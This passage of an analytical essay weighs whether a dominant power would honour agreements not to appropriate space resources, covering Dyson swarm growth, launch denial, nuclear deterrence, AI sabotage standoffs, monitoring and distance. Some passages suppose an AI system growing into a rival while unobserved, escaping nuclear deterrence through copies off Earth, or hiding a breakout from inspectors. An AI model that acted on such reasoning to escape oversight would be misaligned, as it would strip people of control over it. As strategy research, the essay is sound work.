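An actor with modest wants could therefore gain a lot by breaking an agreement. In Moorhouse's example, a winner with logarithmic utility gains only 0.3 in utility by taking all 10,000 units instead of its agreed 5,000. But suppose the winner thinks that a rival left with 5,000 units has a 10% chance of recovering and leaving the winner with a single unit. Breaking the agreement would remove that risk, adding 0.37 in expected utility and more than doubling the total gain. A well-meaning power could have the same motive, since it may be especially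 afraid of a rival it considers cruel.

### Keeping a lead and enlarging it

In his Forethought paper on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson describes two effects of taking resources in space. The first is to make a temporary lead permanent. A country that takes 90% of the Solar System's resources while its technology is ahead will still have them after other countries catch up.

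The second effect would enlarge the lead. A country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the Solar System and become dominant by doing so.

Davidson thinks the first effect follows even if every country takes only its proportionate share. He calls the second plausible but leaves it open. Countries with 40% of world output could foresee this and might claim 40% of the resources, or fight for them. He suggests that the leader might calm them with a credible commitment not to infringe on their sovereignty. A realist would find this odd, because the others would rely on the kind of promise that a dominant actor could later break.

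The first effect also requires the country to keep what it took. With nine times its rivals' energy, it probably could, unless attacking collectors and mines took far fewer resources than defending them.

### Earth, the Sun and other stars

One actor might gain lasting control of humanity's future at any of three stages. It could dominate Earth by using the most capable AI or machines that copy themselves. If nobody managed that, an actor could dominate the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm. If several powers still shared the Sun's energy, they might compete for other stars.

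An agreement on space resources would matter most at the second stage. A power that had already won on Earth could decide who went to space, and by the third stage there would be little left in the Solar System to divide.

An actor that wanted the stars would probably be wrong to skip the second stage, because a rival that took the Sun's energy first could overtake it. Suppose one power sends a ship straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and the journey takes 100 years. Its rival spends 36 years building a Dyson swarm, then uses the energy to launch a probe at half the speed of light. The probe covers the 4.4 light years in about nine years and arrives more than half a century before the ship. The rival could also prevent further departures.

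### How fast could a swarm grow?

The usual timetable for a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on how a civilisation might spread to other galaxies. In its plan, machines take Mercury apart for materials. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, which power machines that mine the planet and launch material into space. Factories turn this material into collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury so the machines can launch more.

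Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight a collector catches becomes useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material from Mercury, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. They allow five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors could lift about five million tonnes in five years, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. Each batch supplies the energy to lift a much larger one, and Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. Processing the final batch takes another five years, which brings the total to about 36 years.

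A power could become dominant without completing the swarm. A partial swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would collect about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Because most of the growth comes late, the project would be about four-fifths of the way through its timetable at that point, with 99.9% of the swarm still to build.

The timetable does not account for heat, which is a serious problem. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that directing all the Sun's power at Mercury would heat its surface to about 97,000 kelvin, while no known material stays solid much above 4,000. If the surface were kept at 2,000 kelvin, roughly the melting point of its rocks and metals, the work would take around 850 years. At 4,000 kelvin it would still take more than 50.

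Asteroids may be a better source of material than Mercury. They are small and scattered, so they lose heat more easily, and lifting material off them takes little energy. At the thickness Armstrong and Sandberg assume, collectors capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about 7% of the asteroid belt's mass, and thinner ones would need less. A power seeking an advantage over its rivals could therefore build collectors without mining Mercury.

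The five-year processing time could also be a large overestimate for factories run by advanced AI. Ignoring limits from heat, a million tonnes of machinery that doubled every month would reach the mass of Mercury in about four years. But nobody has built machines that can mine, refine and manufacture in space, and repair themselves, with so little help. The date of a swarm is very uncertain, but the pattern of growth is easier to predict, because any industry that uses its own output to expand looks small until shortly before it becomes enormous.

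### The value of a head start

An early start is valuable because most of the growth comes late. In one version of the asteroid plan, the collector area is about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover invested $500 million at the start, a rival that began four years later would need about $40 billion to match it.

A great power could afford $40 billion, which is less than two years of NASA's budget. But the price rises to $75 billion after five years and, if the area then doubles every year, passes $1 trillion in the ninth. The rival also has to manufacture and launch all that equipment while the first mover's project keeps growing. The estimate assumes that late equipment costs as much as early equipment, but a follower might copy a better design or buy cheaper launches.

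These figures suggest an answer to the question Davidson left open. Growing 80-fold in four years means roughly tripling every year. Suppose that two blocs produce 60% and 40% of world output and invest in the same proportion. Both grow at this pace until nothing is left to take, and each keeps what it reaches first.

| Larger bloc's head start | Its share of the resources |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
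| 6 months | 72% |
| 1 year | 82% |
| 2 years | 93% |
| 4 years | 99% |

On these assumptions, a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System if it started two years early. With no head start, it would get only its proportionate share.

One objection is that capable rivals would not wait. If output in space triples every year, waiting one year would give up as much growth as a present-day country would by choosing not to grow for almost half a century. Powers with the same technology would all see this and might start within weeks of each other. A one-month head start would raise the larger bloc's share only from 60% to about 62%.

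A long head start therefore needs further explanation. The others might lack the technology, or be too poor or frightened to invest in anything but their own security. They might also fail to notice. An asteroid miner could plausibly say that its first collectors were meant to power the mine. The collectors would be very thin and hard to see edge-on, and some asteroids spend long periods behind the Sun as seen from Earth. But building self-copying industry in space would probably require a larger research effort than the Apollo programme, and that effort would be hard to hide for years.

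A treaty could also give one power a head start. If all the others are holding back because of the non-appropriation principle, a power that breaks it gains the time they take to notice, agree that it is a breach and begin building. This is a reason to monitor an agreement closely, and for each party to be ready to build quickly if the agreement collapses.

Growth on Earth might also decide which power becomes dominant before space resources matter. Humanity's energy use could double about thirteen times before it equalled the sunlight reaching Earth, though waste heat and a shortage of land would probably stop growth sooner. A power that became dominant during that growth could take the Solar System later, without needing to hurry.

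But a power that was losing on Earth might put an unusually large share of its economy into space collectors while the leader concentrated on factories at home. The weaker power therefore has a reason to seize space resources early to escape defeat, and the leader has a reason to act early to prevent that.

### Could the leader keep others out?

A power could also stop rivals from leaving Earth. The best-known proposal for this predates modern AI. Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that whoever controlled low orbit would control access to everything beyond it, and so could dominate Earth. He wanted the United States to withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty and place weapons in low orbit that could stop other states from deploying anything there. He would have let peaceful spacecraft pass if their owners announced their missions in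 advance.

Dolman thought the United States could safely do this because he expected it to rule space fairly benignly. Other countries would have had to take that on trust. He also blamed the treaty for slowing exploration by removing the reward of new territory. The United States did not adopt his plan, even though it was far ahead of every other country in space when he wrote.

Its lead in launching rockets has since grown. According to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81% of the world total. In a podcast episode published in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its very large Starship rocket was in service. If everyone else's launches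 stayed at the 2025 level, SpaceX would need to carry about 23 times as much as it did that year to reach 99%.

SpaceX's competitors may start to launch more. The venture capital firm a16z counts fourteen organisations that successfully launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) reports that China recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time in the summer of 2026, and that a Chinese start-up, LandSpace, recovered one a few weeks later. Reusing boosters is a large part of why SpaceX's launches are cheap. SpaceX first landed one in December 2015, so China was more than ten years behind on this measure, whereas in AI it was a few months behind. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers China able and willing to spend what it takes to compete.

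Launching the most rockets does not stop anyone else from launching. Parrack and Davidson asked whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" using the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Trump ordered in January 2025. The interceptors are armed satellites meant to hit missiles soon after launch. A rocket carrying mining equipment would be a similar target, and in some ways an easier one, because it would leave from a known site.

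However, satellites in low orbit circle the Earth in about ninety minutes, so at any moment most interceptors would be too far away to hit a particular rocket. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that missile defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, with upfront costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They consider this a poor choice because Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Forethought lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites among the ways rivals might fight back.

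Some rivals already seem to be preparing. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a Russian and Chinese plan for weapons against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. One Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. Starlink doesn't stop anyone from reaching orbit, so the label may be propaganda or a way to win funding. The plan also suggests that a large lead can provoke a response before the leader has tried to deny others access to space.

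Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to lock rivals out of space but not to use it. This restraint seems likely while those rivals have nuclear weapons, because shooting down a country's rockets would be an act of war, and the interceptors might also look like preparation for disarming that country. An actor whose AI had made it safe from nuclear retaliation would have less reason to hold back.

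Spreading debris in orbit would be a cruder form of denial. Moorhouse examined it in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note he described as rough. Debris threatens satellites far more than departing spacecraft, because a satellite spends years among the fragments while a rocket passes through in minutes. He estimates that a collision with debris would currently end the mission of about one launch in two million. Even a severe accidental cascade, in which fragments from each collision caused more collisions, would probably not stop launches beyond Earth.

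Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about an actor that deliberately filled orbits with debris after establishing a self-sustaining industry in space, because it would no longer need the launches that everyone else depended on. But shielding could make departures from Earth very hard to block, fragments gradually fall out of low orbit, and creating enough debris would be difficult to do quickly or secretly. He concludes that a ban on creating debris would be worthwhile and fairly easy to verify.

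A first mover may not need weapons or debris to stay ahead. Parrack and Davidson also discuss peaceful advantages, such as having the best orbital positions, more chances to learn from failure, better space robots and equipment made from material already in space. This last advantage could be the largest, because a factory on an asteroid would avoid the cost of launching its products from Earth. Rivals might be unable to catch up even if they could reach space freely.

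### Keep-out zones on the Moon

Two lunar cases involve the same motive on a much smaller scale. Near the Moon's poles, a few high ridges and crater rims receive sunlight almost all year, so solar panels there would seldom need batteries. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski 2016) puts their total area at about one square kilometre. It describes a hypothetical country that places a telescope on one of these peaks to study the Sun. Other countries' vehicles would disturb the observations, so the operator could ask everyone to stay away. The country would then control the peak without claiming to own it, and the telescope could be built with existing technology.

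The operator might sincerely want to study the Sun, but a rival could not easily tell and would lose the site either way. Because there are so few peaks, a country with no immediate plans for one might still want to get there first.

Fear of exclusion has already influenced policy. In 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. In the order, reproduced in NASA Watch's *Let's Do Nukes on the Moon*, he noted that China and Russia had announced plans to place a reactor there by the mid-2030s. He warned that the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" that would hinder the American Artemis programme. According to Scientific American, the treaty's requirement to act with due regard for others' activities could support such a zone.

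A reactor on the Moon would have ordinary uses, especially during the two-week nights. But the order also cites the risk that other countries could exclude the United States as a reason to hurry, and China and Russia could reason the same way about an American reactor. Each side would have this reason to hurry if it believed the other might exclude it, even if neither was dominant or greedy.

### Who would be left to deny?

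Preventive appropriation fits poorly as a motive for an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. An actor with a secure lead has no rival to keep away from the asteroids. If a rival is still dangerous, the lead isn't secure, and the rival may be able to punish the actor for seizing them.

The motive should therefore be strongest when a lead is large but might not last. Seizing resources prevents a rival's recovery only if the seizure succeeds and the rival would otherwise have recovered. Suppose a power with a narrow lead has a 20% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of otherwise facing a dangerous rival later. Seizure would then prevent that threat 18% of the time. With a larger lead, both chances might be 60%, and seizure would prevent the threat 36% of the time. With an overwhelming lead, success would be certain but the chance of a dangerous rival might be only 2%, so seizure would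 prevent the threat 2% of the time.

Two per cent might still be enough to justify seizing the resources. If doing so used a thousandth of what the dominant actor had, it might regard the seizure as worthwhile insurance against losing everything. But it could protect itself in other ways. A claim on paper would not keep others off an asteroid, so the actor would need to patrol or occupy the places it wanted to keep others out of. If it could do that, it could also control who launched rockets or owned self-copying machines, and leave the asteroids unclaimed. That would break the promise of free access to space, though not necessarily the promise against appropriation.

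The remaining rivals might be inside the dominant power. Davidson argued that a government could stop half of its economy from breaking away to outgrow the other half. In space, a much smaller group could be dangerous. If $500 million of equipment can grow 80-fold in four years, a mining company, a disloyal general or an AI system might need only a few machines and some time unobserved to become a rival. A ruler who feared this would have a reason to control every resource.

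Taking more territory can also create such rivals. When Britain defeated France in the Seven Years' War, its politicians argued over whether to keep Canada or the sugar island of Guadeloupe. Guadeloupe was worth more in trade, but keeping Canada would remove the French threat to Britain's American colonies. Some writers warned that the colonists would be harder to govern once they no longer needed protection from France. Britain kept Canada in 1763 and was at war with the colonists by 1775.

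An actor that fears its own subordinates might therefore prefer to leave distant resources untouched, at least until it trusts the people or machines it would send. The difficulty of controlling settlements far from Earth gives even a dominant actor a reason to wait, whether or not it respects a treaty.

### The waste of racing

Racing for resources destroys part of their value, because the winner has to take them too early. Suppose a site will be worth 1,000 when it first becomes usable, and occupying it costs 100. An owner with no competitors would wait until then to occupy it. But if the first to arrive keeps the site, someone will go as soon as the future 1,000 is worth more than 100 today. With a discount factor of 0.9, that happens about 22 years too early, and the winner only breaks even.

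A stronger competitor wastes less. If the leader can occupy the site for 50 while its rival would have to pay 100, the leader only needs to arrive just before the rival would, and makes a profit of about 50. Without a rival, the leader could wait until the site was useful, which would be worth about 95 in the same terms. Having a rival therefore reduces the site's value to the leader by nearly half, even though the rival never gets there.

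The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the stars in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists who reach a new star use local resources to build the next generation of ships. They can build slowly and save most of the resources, or use more of them to launch faster ships. Those who choose speed reach the next stars first, leaving depleted systems behind them. After many generations, their descendants make up the frontier, even if most of the original colonists saved their resources.

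Among Hanson's colonists, selection produces the waste as long as nobody can enforce a slower pace, even if none of them are malicious or want to win. Rivals could prevent this waste with a binding agreement and divide what they saved, which strengthens the case for negotiating before anyone has won. But it gives a single dominant actor little reason to keep the agreement afterwards, because an actor with no competitors can avoid most of the waste anyway. If its own companies or settlements could keep whatever they reached first, however, the race would begin again among them.

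Even an actor without rivals has some reason to start collecting sunlight early, because energy that nobody collects is lost, while ice and metal will still be there in a thousand years. Other countries watching someone build a swarm of solar collectors would find it hard to tell whether the builder wanted to keep the light from them or only to avoid wasting it.

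## What outside pressure would remain?

Countries that saw one actor building a swarm of solar collectors would want a way to stop it. They might threaten its cities, sabotage its computers or withhold goods it needed. The actor might also hold back because it was unsure of its strength, or because it could not control what it built far from Earth. How much these constraints would matter depends on the size of its lead.

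If an actor has a partial lead, its rivals can still seriously harm it by ordinary means. With a large lead, it could win any war fought without nuclear weapons. With a complete lead, no outsider could seriously harm it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place, and a "strategic monopoly", which leaves rivals at one state's mercy.

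### When the conclusion is true by definition

Only a complete lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest use the term only for a position its holder can keep indefinitely. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, defines it as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear weapons without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

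Realists conclude that nothing outside can stop an actor with a decisive lead. If that is what "decisive" means, the conclusion is true by definition, whatever the facts about submarines or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning when they write that a state that has built superintelligence has not gained a decisive military advantage if deterrence still works. LawAI likewise argues that the winner of the race to build AGI will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives.

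But defining that position doesn't show that anyone will ever be in it, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could be. The factual questions are whether any actor will gain a complete lead, and how much of an agreement an actor with a smaller lead could break.

### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to devastate the attacker. This ability to retaliate, called a second-strike capability, limits even much stronger opponents. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot push Russia very far on matters the Russian government considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, make this comparison in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They think deterrence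 will probably survive AI.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less sure. An attacker would have to stop the other side from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks a country far ahead in AI might manage all this by the mid-2030s. Satellites would look for the faint wakes of submarines, underwater drones would follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the remaining missiles.

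The submarines would be especially hard to find and destroy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that seawater blocks radar and that modern submarines are quiet enough to collide with one another by accident. A navy can also mislead a searcher by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 60% chance of destroying all ten.

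*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking. The prize must then be worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 60% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 683. At 99%, a prize worth about 20 is enough. An attacker that only weighed gains against losses would not need certainty. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that most leaders would demand it, because even if only 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, it could do terrible damage, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. They are probably right about most leaders. But a leader who valued the resources of the Solar System at 1,000, as much as avoiding retaliation,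 would strike with a chance of success just over 50%.

Costs currently favour the side that wants to retaliate. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a country can overwhelm its enemy's defences by building more missiles. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this, giving the example of an interceptor that costs only $100,000. But that would require a hundredfold fall in costs, and he forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors, would help the retaliating side further.

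Speed might help the attacker more than cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that countries usually take a very long time to modify their strategic weapons, so AI might find weaknesses faster than engineers could fix them. But the attacker would also face delays, because it would have to build, launch and learn to use its new satellites and interceptors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans even if they were backed by superintelligence. Edward Geist goes further and argues that AI might help hide weapons more than it helps find them, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

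These arguments make a complete lead over a major nuclear power look hard to achieve, at least by methods people already understand. Winter-Levy concedes that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of.

Yet an actor that wants asteroids may not need to disarm anyone. It can send mining machines and leave its rivals to decide whether the asteroids are worth risking nuclear war. Winter-Levy says that nuclear threats work when a state's core interests are at stake, such as its territory or the survival of its government. It would be hard to believe that Russia would risk losing Moscow, or China Beijing, over an asteroid. A growing Dyson swarm could eventually threaten a rival's survival, but there might never be a particular moment that justified a nuclear launch. Nuclear weapons therefore protect countries much better than they protect the non-appropriation principle.

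Nuclear threats also work only on an actor with something to lose on Earth. Retaliation might deter an AI system with copies and factories elsewhere in the Solar System less than it would a government whose voters live in cities on Earth.

The pressure could become more dangerous as it became less reliable. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to use AI in risky ways, such as to speed up launch decisions. A weaker state might preserve its deterrent this way, but with a greater risk of accidental war.

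### Sabotage before the lead is complete

Weaker powers could also attack an AI project that was about to make their rival dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would start by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, openly hack the cooling or power systems of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres or threaten other targets. States that expected such attacks would not try for dominance.

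They think such a standoff already exists. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

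The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps and partly in secret, so China would have no obvious point at which to strike. Its attack might fail, the United States might rebuild, and a cyberattack that did enough damage could provoke nuclear retaliation. China might therefore prefer to risk American domination.

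A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their article, suggested drawing a clearer line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Such research would probably take months to produce a superintelligence, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. But the change to automated research may itself be gradual. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and that no country has treated this as a reason to attack.

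Rivals could miss the advance that mattered, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Countries could see more of each other's work if they agreed to monitoring. But if AI made data centres very hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only way left to sabotage them, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable.

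Some strategists at the RAND Corporation would rather make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. This would lower the risk of war, but it would also weaken sabotage as a check on the leader, so something else would have to restrain the leader.

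Even successful sabotage may only delay the leader. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A delay still helps a rival that can catch up in the meantime. But once the leader can stop or survive any attack, the threat of sabotage no longer restrains it.

### Growing in step

Rivals could instead agree never to let anyone get that far ahead. In Moorhouse's scheme for Forethought, two powers grow at the same rate, so a 60 to 40 split stays 60 to 40, and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. He says this requires that each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, that no single breach can be decisive, and that both are patient enough to value later cooperation, as in the repeated game. An AI system that both sides build to enforce the terms could also add some pressure.

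Moorhouse compares this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers might likewise each leave some of their own capabilities vulnerable to being disabled by the other. Either power would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worthwhile. But each government would have to give up some protection on purpose, which would be hard to accept if it distrusted its rival.

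Some Cold War treaty violations were much easier to detect than others. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which was never important enough to decide the Cold War. But it also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Large data centres are more like the radar, but software improvements would be harder to detect, as the weapons research was. Moorhouse worries that the technology for a breakout might be easy to build up in secret.

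A breakout could start very small if machines can build more machines. Suppose two equal powers agree to double their output once a year, but one hides 1% of its economy and lets that part double every month. After a little over seven months, the hidden part is as large as the declared part, and the cheat has about twice its rival's output. Inspectors who came once a year would arrive too late. If the hidden part doubled every six months instead, they would have more than six years to find it before it matched the declared part.

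Growing in step works best when each side's growth is slow or easy to see. It can stop a partial lead from becoming a large one. But once a breakout has succeeded, the weaker side's threat to retaliate in kind no longer deters the stronger side.

### Not knowing how strong one is

A power could have a complete lead without knowing it. In 1960 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many Americans, including John F. Kennedy, believed it was behind. The Soviet Union had only a handful ready to launch, and satellite photographs soon revealed the American lead. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, worked out how a surprise attack might destroy the Soviet nuclear force. But he could not rule out that a few surviving weapons would kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy did not attack.

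How much doubt restrains an actor depends on what it stands to lose. In Moorhouse's example, a power that breaks an agreement to split evenly takes the same gamble as one that refuses to sign it, so it needs to be just as sure of winning. With logarithmic utility, it should break the agreement only if it is more than about 92% sure that its advantage is decisive. A power that values every unit equally needs to be only about 50% sure.

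Doubt about rivals' abilities may last longer with AI than it did with missiles, because nobody can count an AI system's abilities from a photograph. American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials still refused to believe it, according to the Modern War Institute. A rival's progress in AI would probably leave less clear evidence, so an actor that thought itself far ahead would have to wonder what others were hiding.

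But leaders do not always doubt when they should. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. An actor in the first phase might think its lead was complete when it was not, and start a war it could lose. An actor that trusted its AI for good reasons might instead believe the system's prediction that an attack would succeed.

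An actor's doubt about its position protects off-world resources less than it protects countries, because mining can start small, while a disarming nuclear strike has to be large from the start. The actor can also keep growing and wait until it is surer. Still, unlike the threats, doubt can restrain an actor that nobody could actually stop.

### Needing other people's goods

A strong country may hold back because it needs something that a weaker one makes. In April 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in response to American tariffs. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May, and that autumn the two governments suspended many of their measures against each other for a year. The magnets were a tiny part of the American economy, but companies could not quickly replace them.

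Chips could give other countries similar influence over a leader in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many advanced chips it has, and Taiwan is central to making them. An embargo would stop the leader's stock of chips from growing, though the leader could keep using those it already owned. If the stock would otherwise have doubled every year, three years without new chips would leave the leader with an eighth of what it had expected. The faster the stock would have grown, the more an embargo would hurt, as long as the leader depended on imports.

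That dependence might not last long. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to make advanced chips at home, partly because of the danger to Taiwan. Very capable AI and robots might also make it possible to replace a foreign supplier in months instead of years. In Davidson's example of a sudden end to trade, the leader recovers within weeks if its output doubles every month.

The leader may also have power over its suppliers. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. In that case, a foreign company with a near-monopoly helped the leader stay ahead instead of restraining it.

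Industry in space would depend on Earth at first, particularly for chips, which are light to transport and very hard to make. A country that supplied them could demand that the industry's owner keep to the treaty. The supplier's influence would end once factories in space could make everything they needed. Patell and Guest think a dominant United States would still forgo the world's admiration by ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this loss would be enough to make its promises credible.

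### Distance

An empire in space could send orders no faster than light, and its ships would be slower. A radio message takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about four hours to reach Neptune. These delays would hardly be a problem for a ruler on Earth, who would hear of a revolt the same day.

Settlements around other stars would be harder to control. If one at Alpha Centauri rebelled, the news would take 4.4 years to reach Earth, and a force travelling at half the speed of light would need almost nine more years to get there. If the settlement's industry doubled every year, it would be more than 8,000 times its original size by the time the force arrived.

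News of a conquest could take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment would then be useless. It would take a lot of resources, and each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishing to others. The delay would also undermine trade, because a party in our galaxy might keep its side of a bargain for two million years before learning that its partner in Andromeda had cheated.

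Distant settlements could still be safe from conquest if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a star system requires far fewer resources than capturing it. A defender has a star's entire energy output nearby, whereas an attacker has to bring its equipment across light years and slow down on arrival. Forethought treats defence dominance as a possibility and does not try to prove it. One reason to doubt it is that an attacker might be able to destroy a settlement it could never capture, since each kilogram of a projectile moving at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 3.3 million tonnes of TNT. Millions of scattered energy collectors would be harder to destroy than a city, though, and nobody knows which side would have the advantage.

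Even if defenders do have the advantage, it protects whoever has already settled a system. It would help a rebellious colony resist the dominant actor that founded it, but not countries on Earth that had never reached the asteroids. Within the Solar System, it could make an early seizure permanent.

The proposal in Forethought's paper would remove much of the restraint that distance provides. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the settlement the probe founded. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It would also let no further probe leave without its own nightwatchman. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves.

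Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. A badly chosen code might last almost forever. A fault shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every settlement, but giving them different designs would make it more likely that one fails. They would also need to monitor every large industrial site. Even the proposal's supporters would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

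For an agreement on space resources, it matters most who writes that code. Several powers could write it together while none is dominant, which could protect the weaker ones later. A dominant actor that wrote it alone could use it to protect its own claims and to rule settlements that distance would otherwise have made independent.

### Other civilisations

A dominant actor on Earth might not be the strongest in the universe. Nick Bostrom speculates in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that much more powerful beings may exist, perhaps advanced civilisations or the creators of a simulation we live in. They might share norms about how newcomers should behave, and Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence built by humans should try to respect them. The dominant actor could then have a reason to be modest, either from fear of punishment or from a wish to belong to a wider community.

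Pressure from aliens is speculative, since nobody has any evidence that they exist. They might also be too far away to respond for thousands of years. We don't know what their norms would be either. They might object to a power that broke its promises to weaker neighbours, or they might not care about a treaty among the governments of one planet. Fear of aliens could even be a reason to seize resources sooner, for defence.

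### Would everything fail at once?

A complete lead requires every effective outside restraint to fail. One AI breakthrough could weaken nuclear retaliation, sabotage and an embargo together, because the same AI might find submarines, guard data centres and design substitutes for foreign chips. If each restraint had an even chance of failing, all three would therefore fail more often than the one time in eight expected if their failures were independent.

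An actor could also break the non-appropriation principle without a complete lead if it reached the resources first and held them, while its rivals decided that no single new mine was worth a war. In the table, an actor's lead in space roughly matches its lead on Earth. An actor much further ahead in space could face less resistance there than its lead on Earth suggests.

| Constraint | How it works | Partial lead | Large lead | Complete lead |
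|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Surviving weapons could devastate the actor | Holds for vital interests, weakly for asteroids | Holds for vital interests, weakly for asteroids | Fails by definition |
| Sabotage | Rivals damage AI projects or early space industry | Holds if they can see and reach the target | Uncertain, and may only delay the actor | Fails by definition |
| Growth in step | Each side punishes small breaches before they become decisive | Holds with fast, reliable monitoring | Mostly fails, because the balance has gone | Fails by definition |
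| Doubt | The actor fears that its lead is smaller than it looks | Holds | Holds if the actor is cautious | Holds only until the actor is sure of its lead |
| Foreign goods | An embargo stops the actor's growth | Holds | Holds until the actor can replace the goods | Fails by definition |
| Distance | Orders and forces arrive too late to control settlements | Weak within the Solar System | Weak within the Solar System | May hold between stars, unless loyal AI travels with the settlers |
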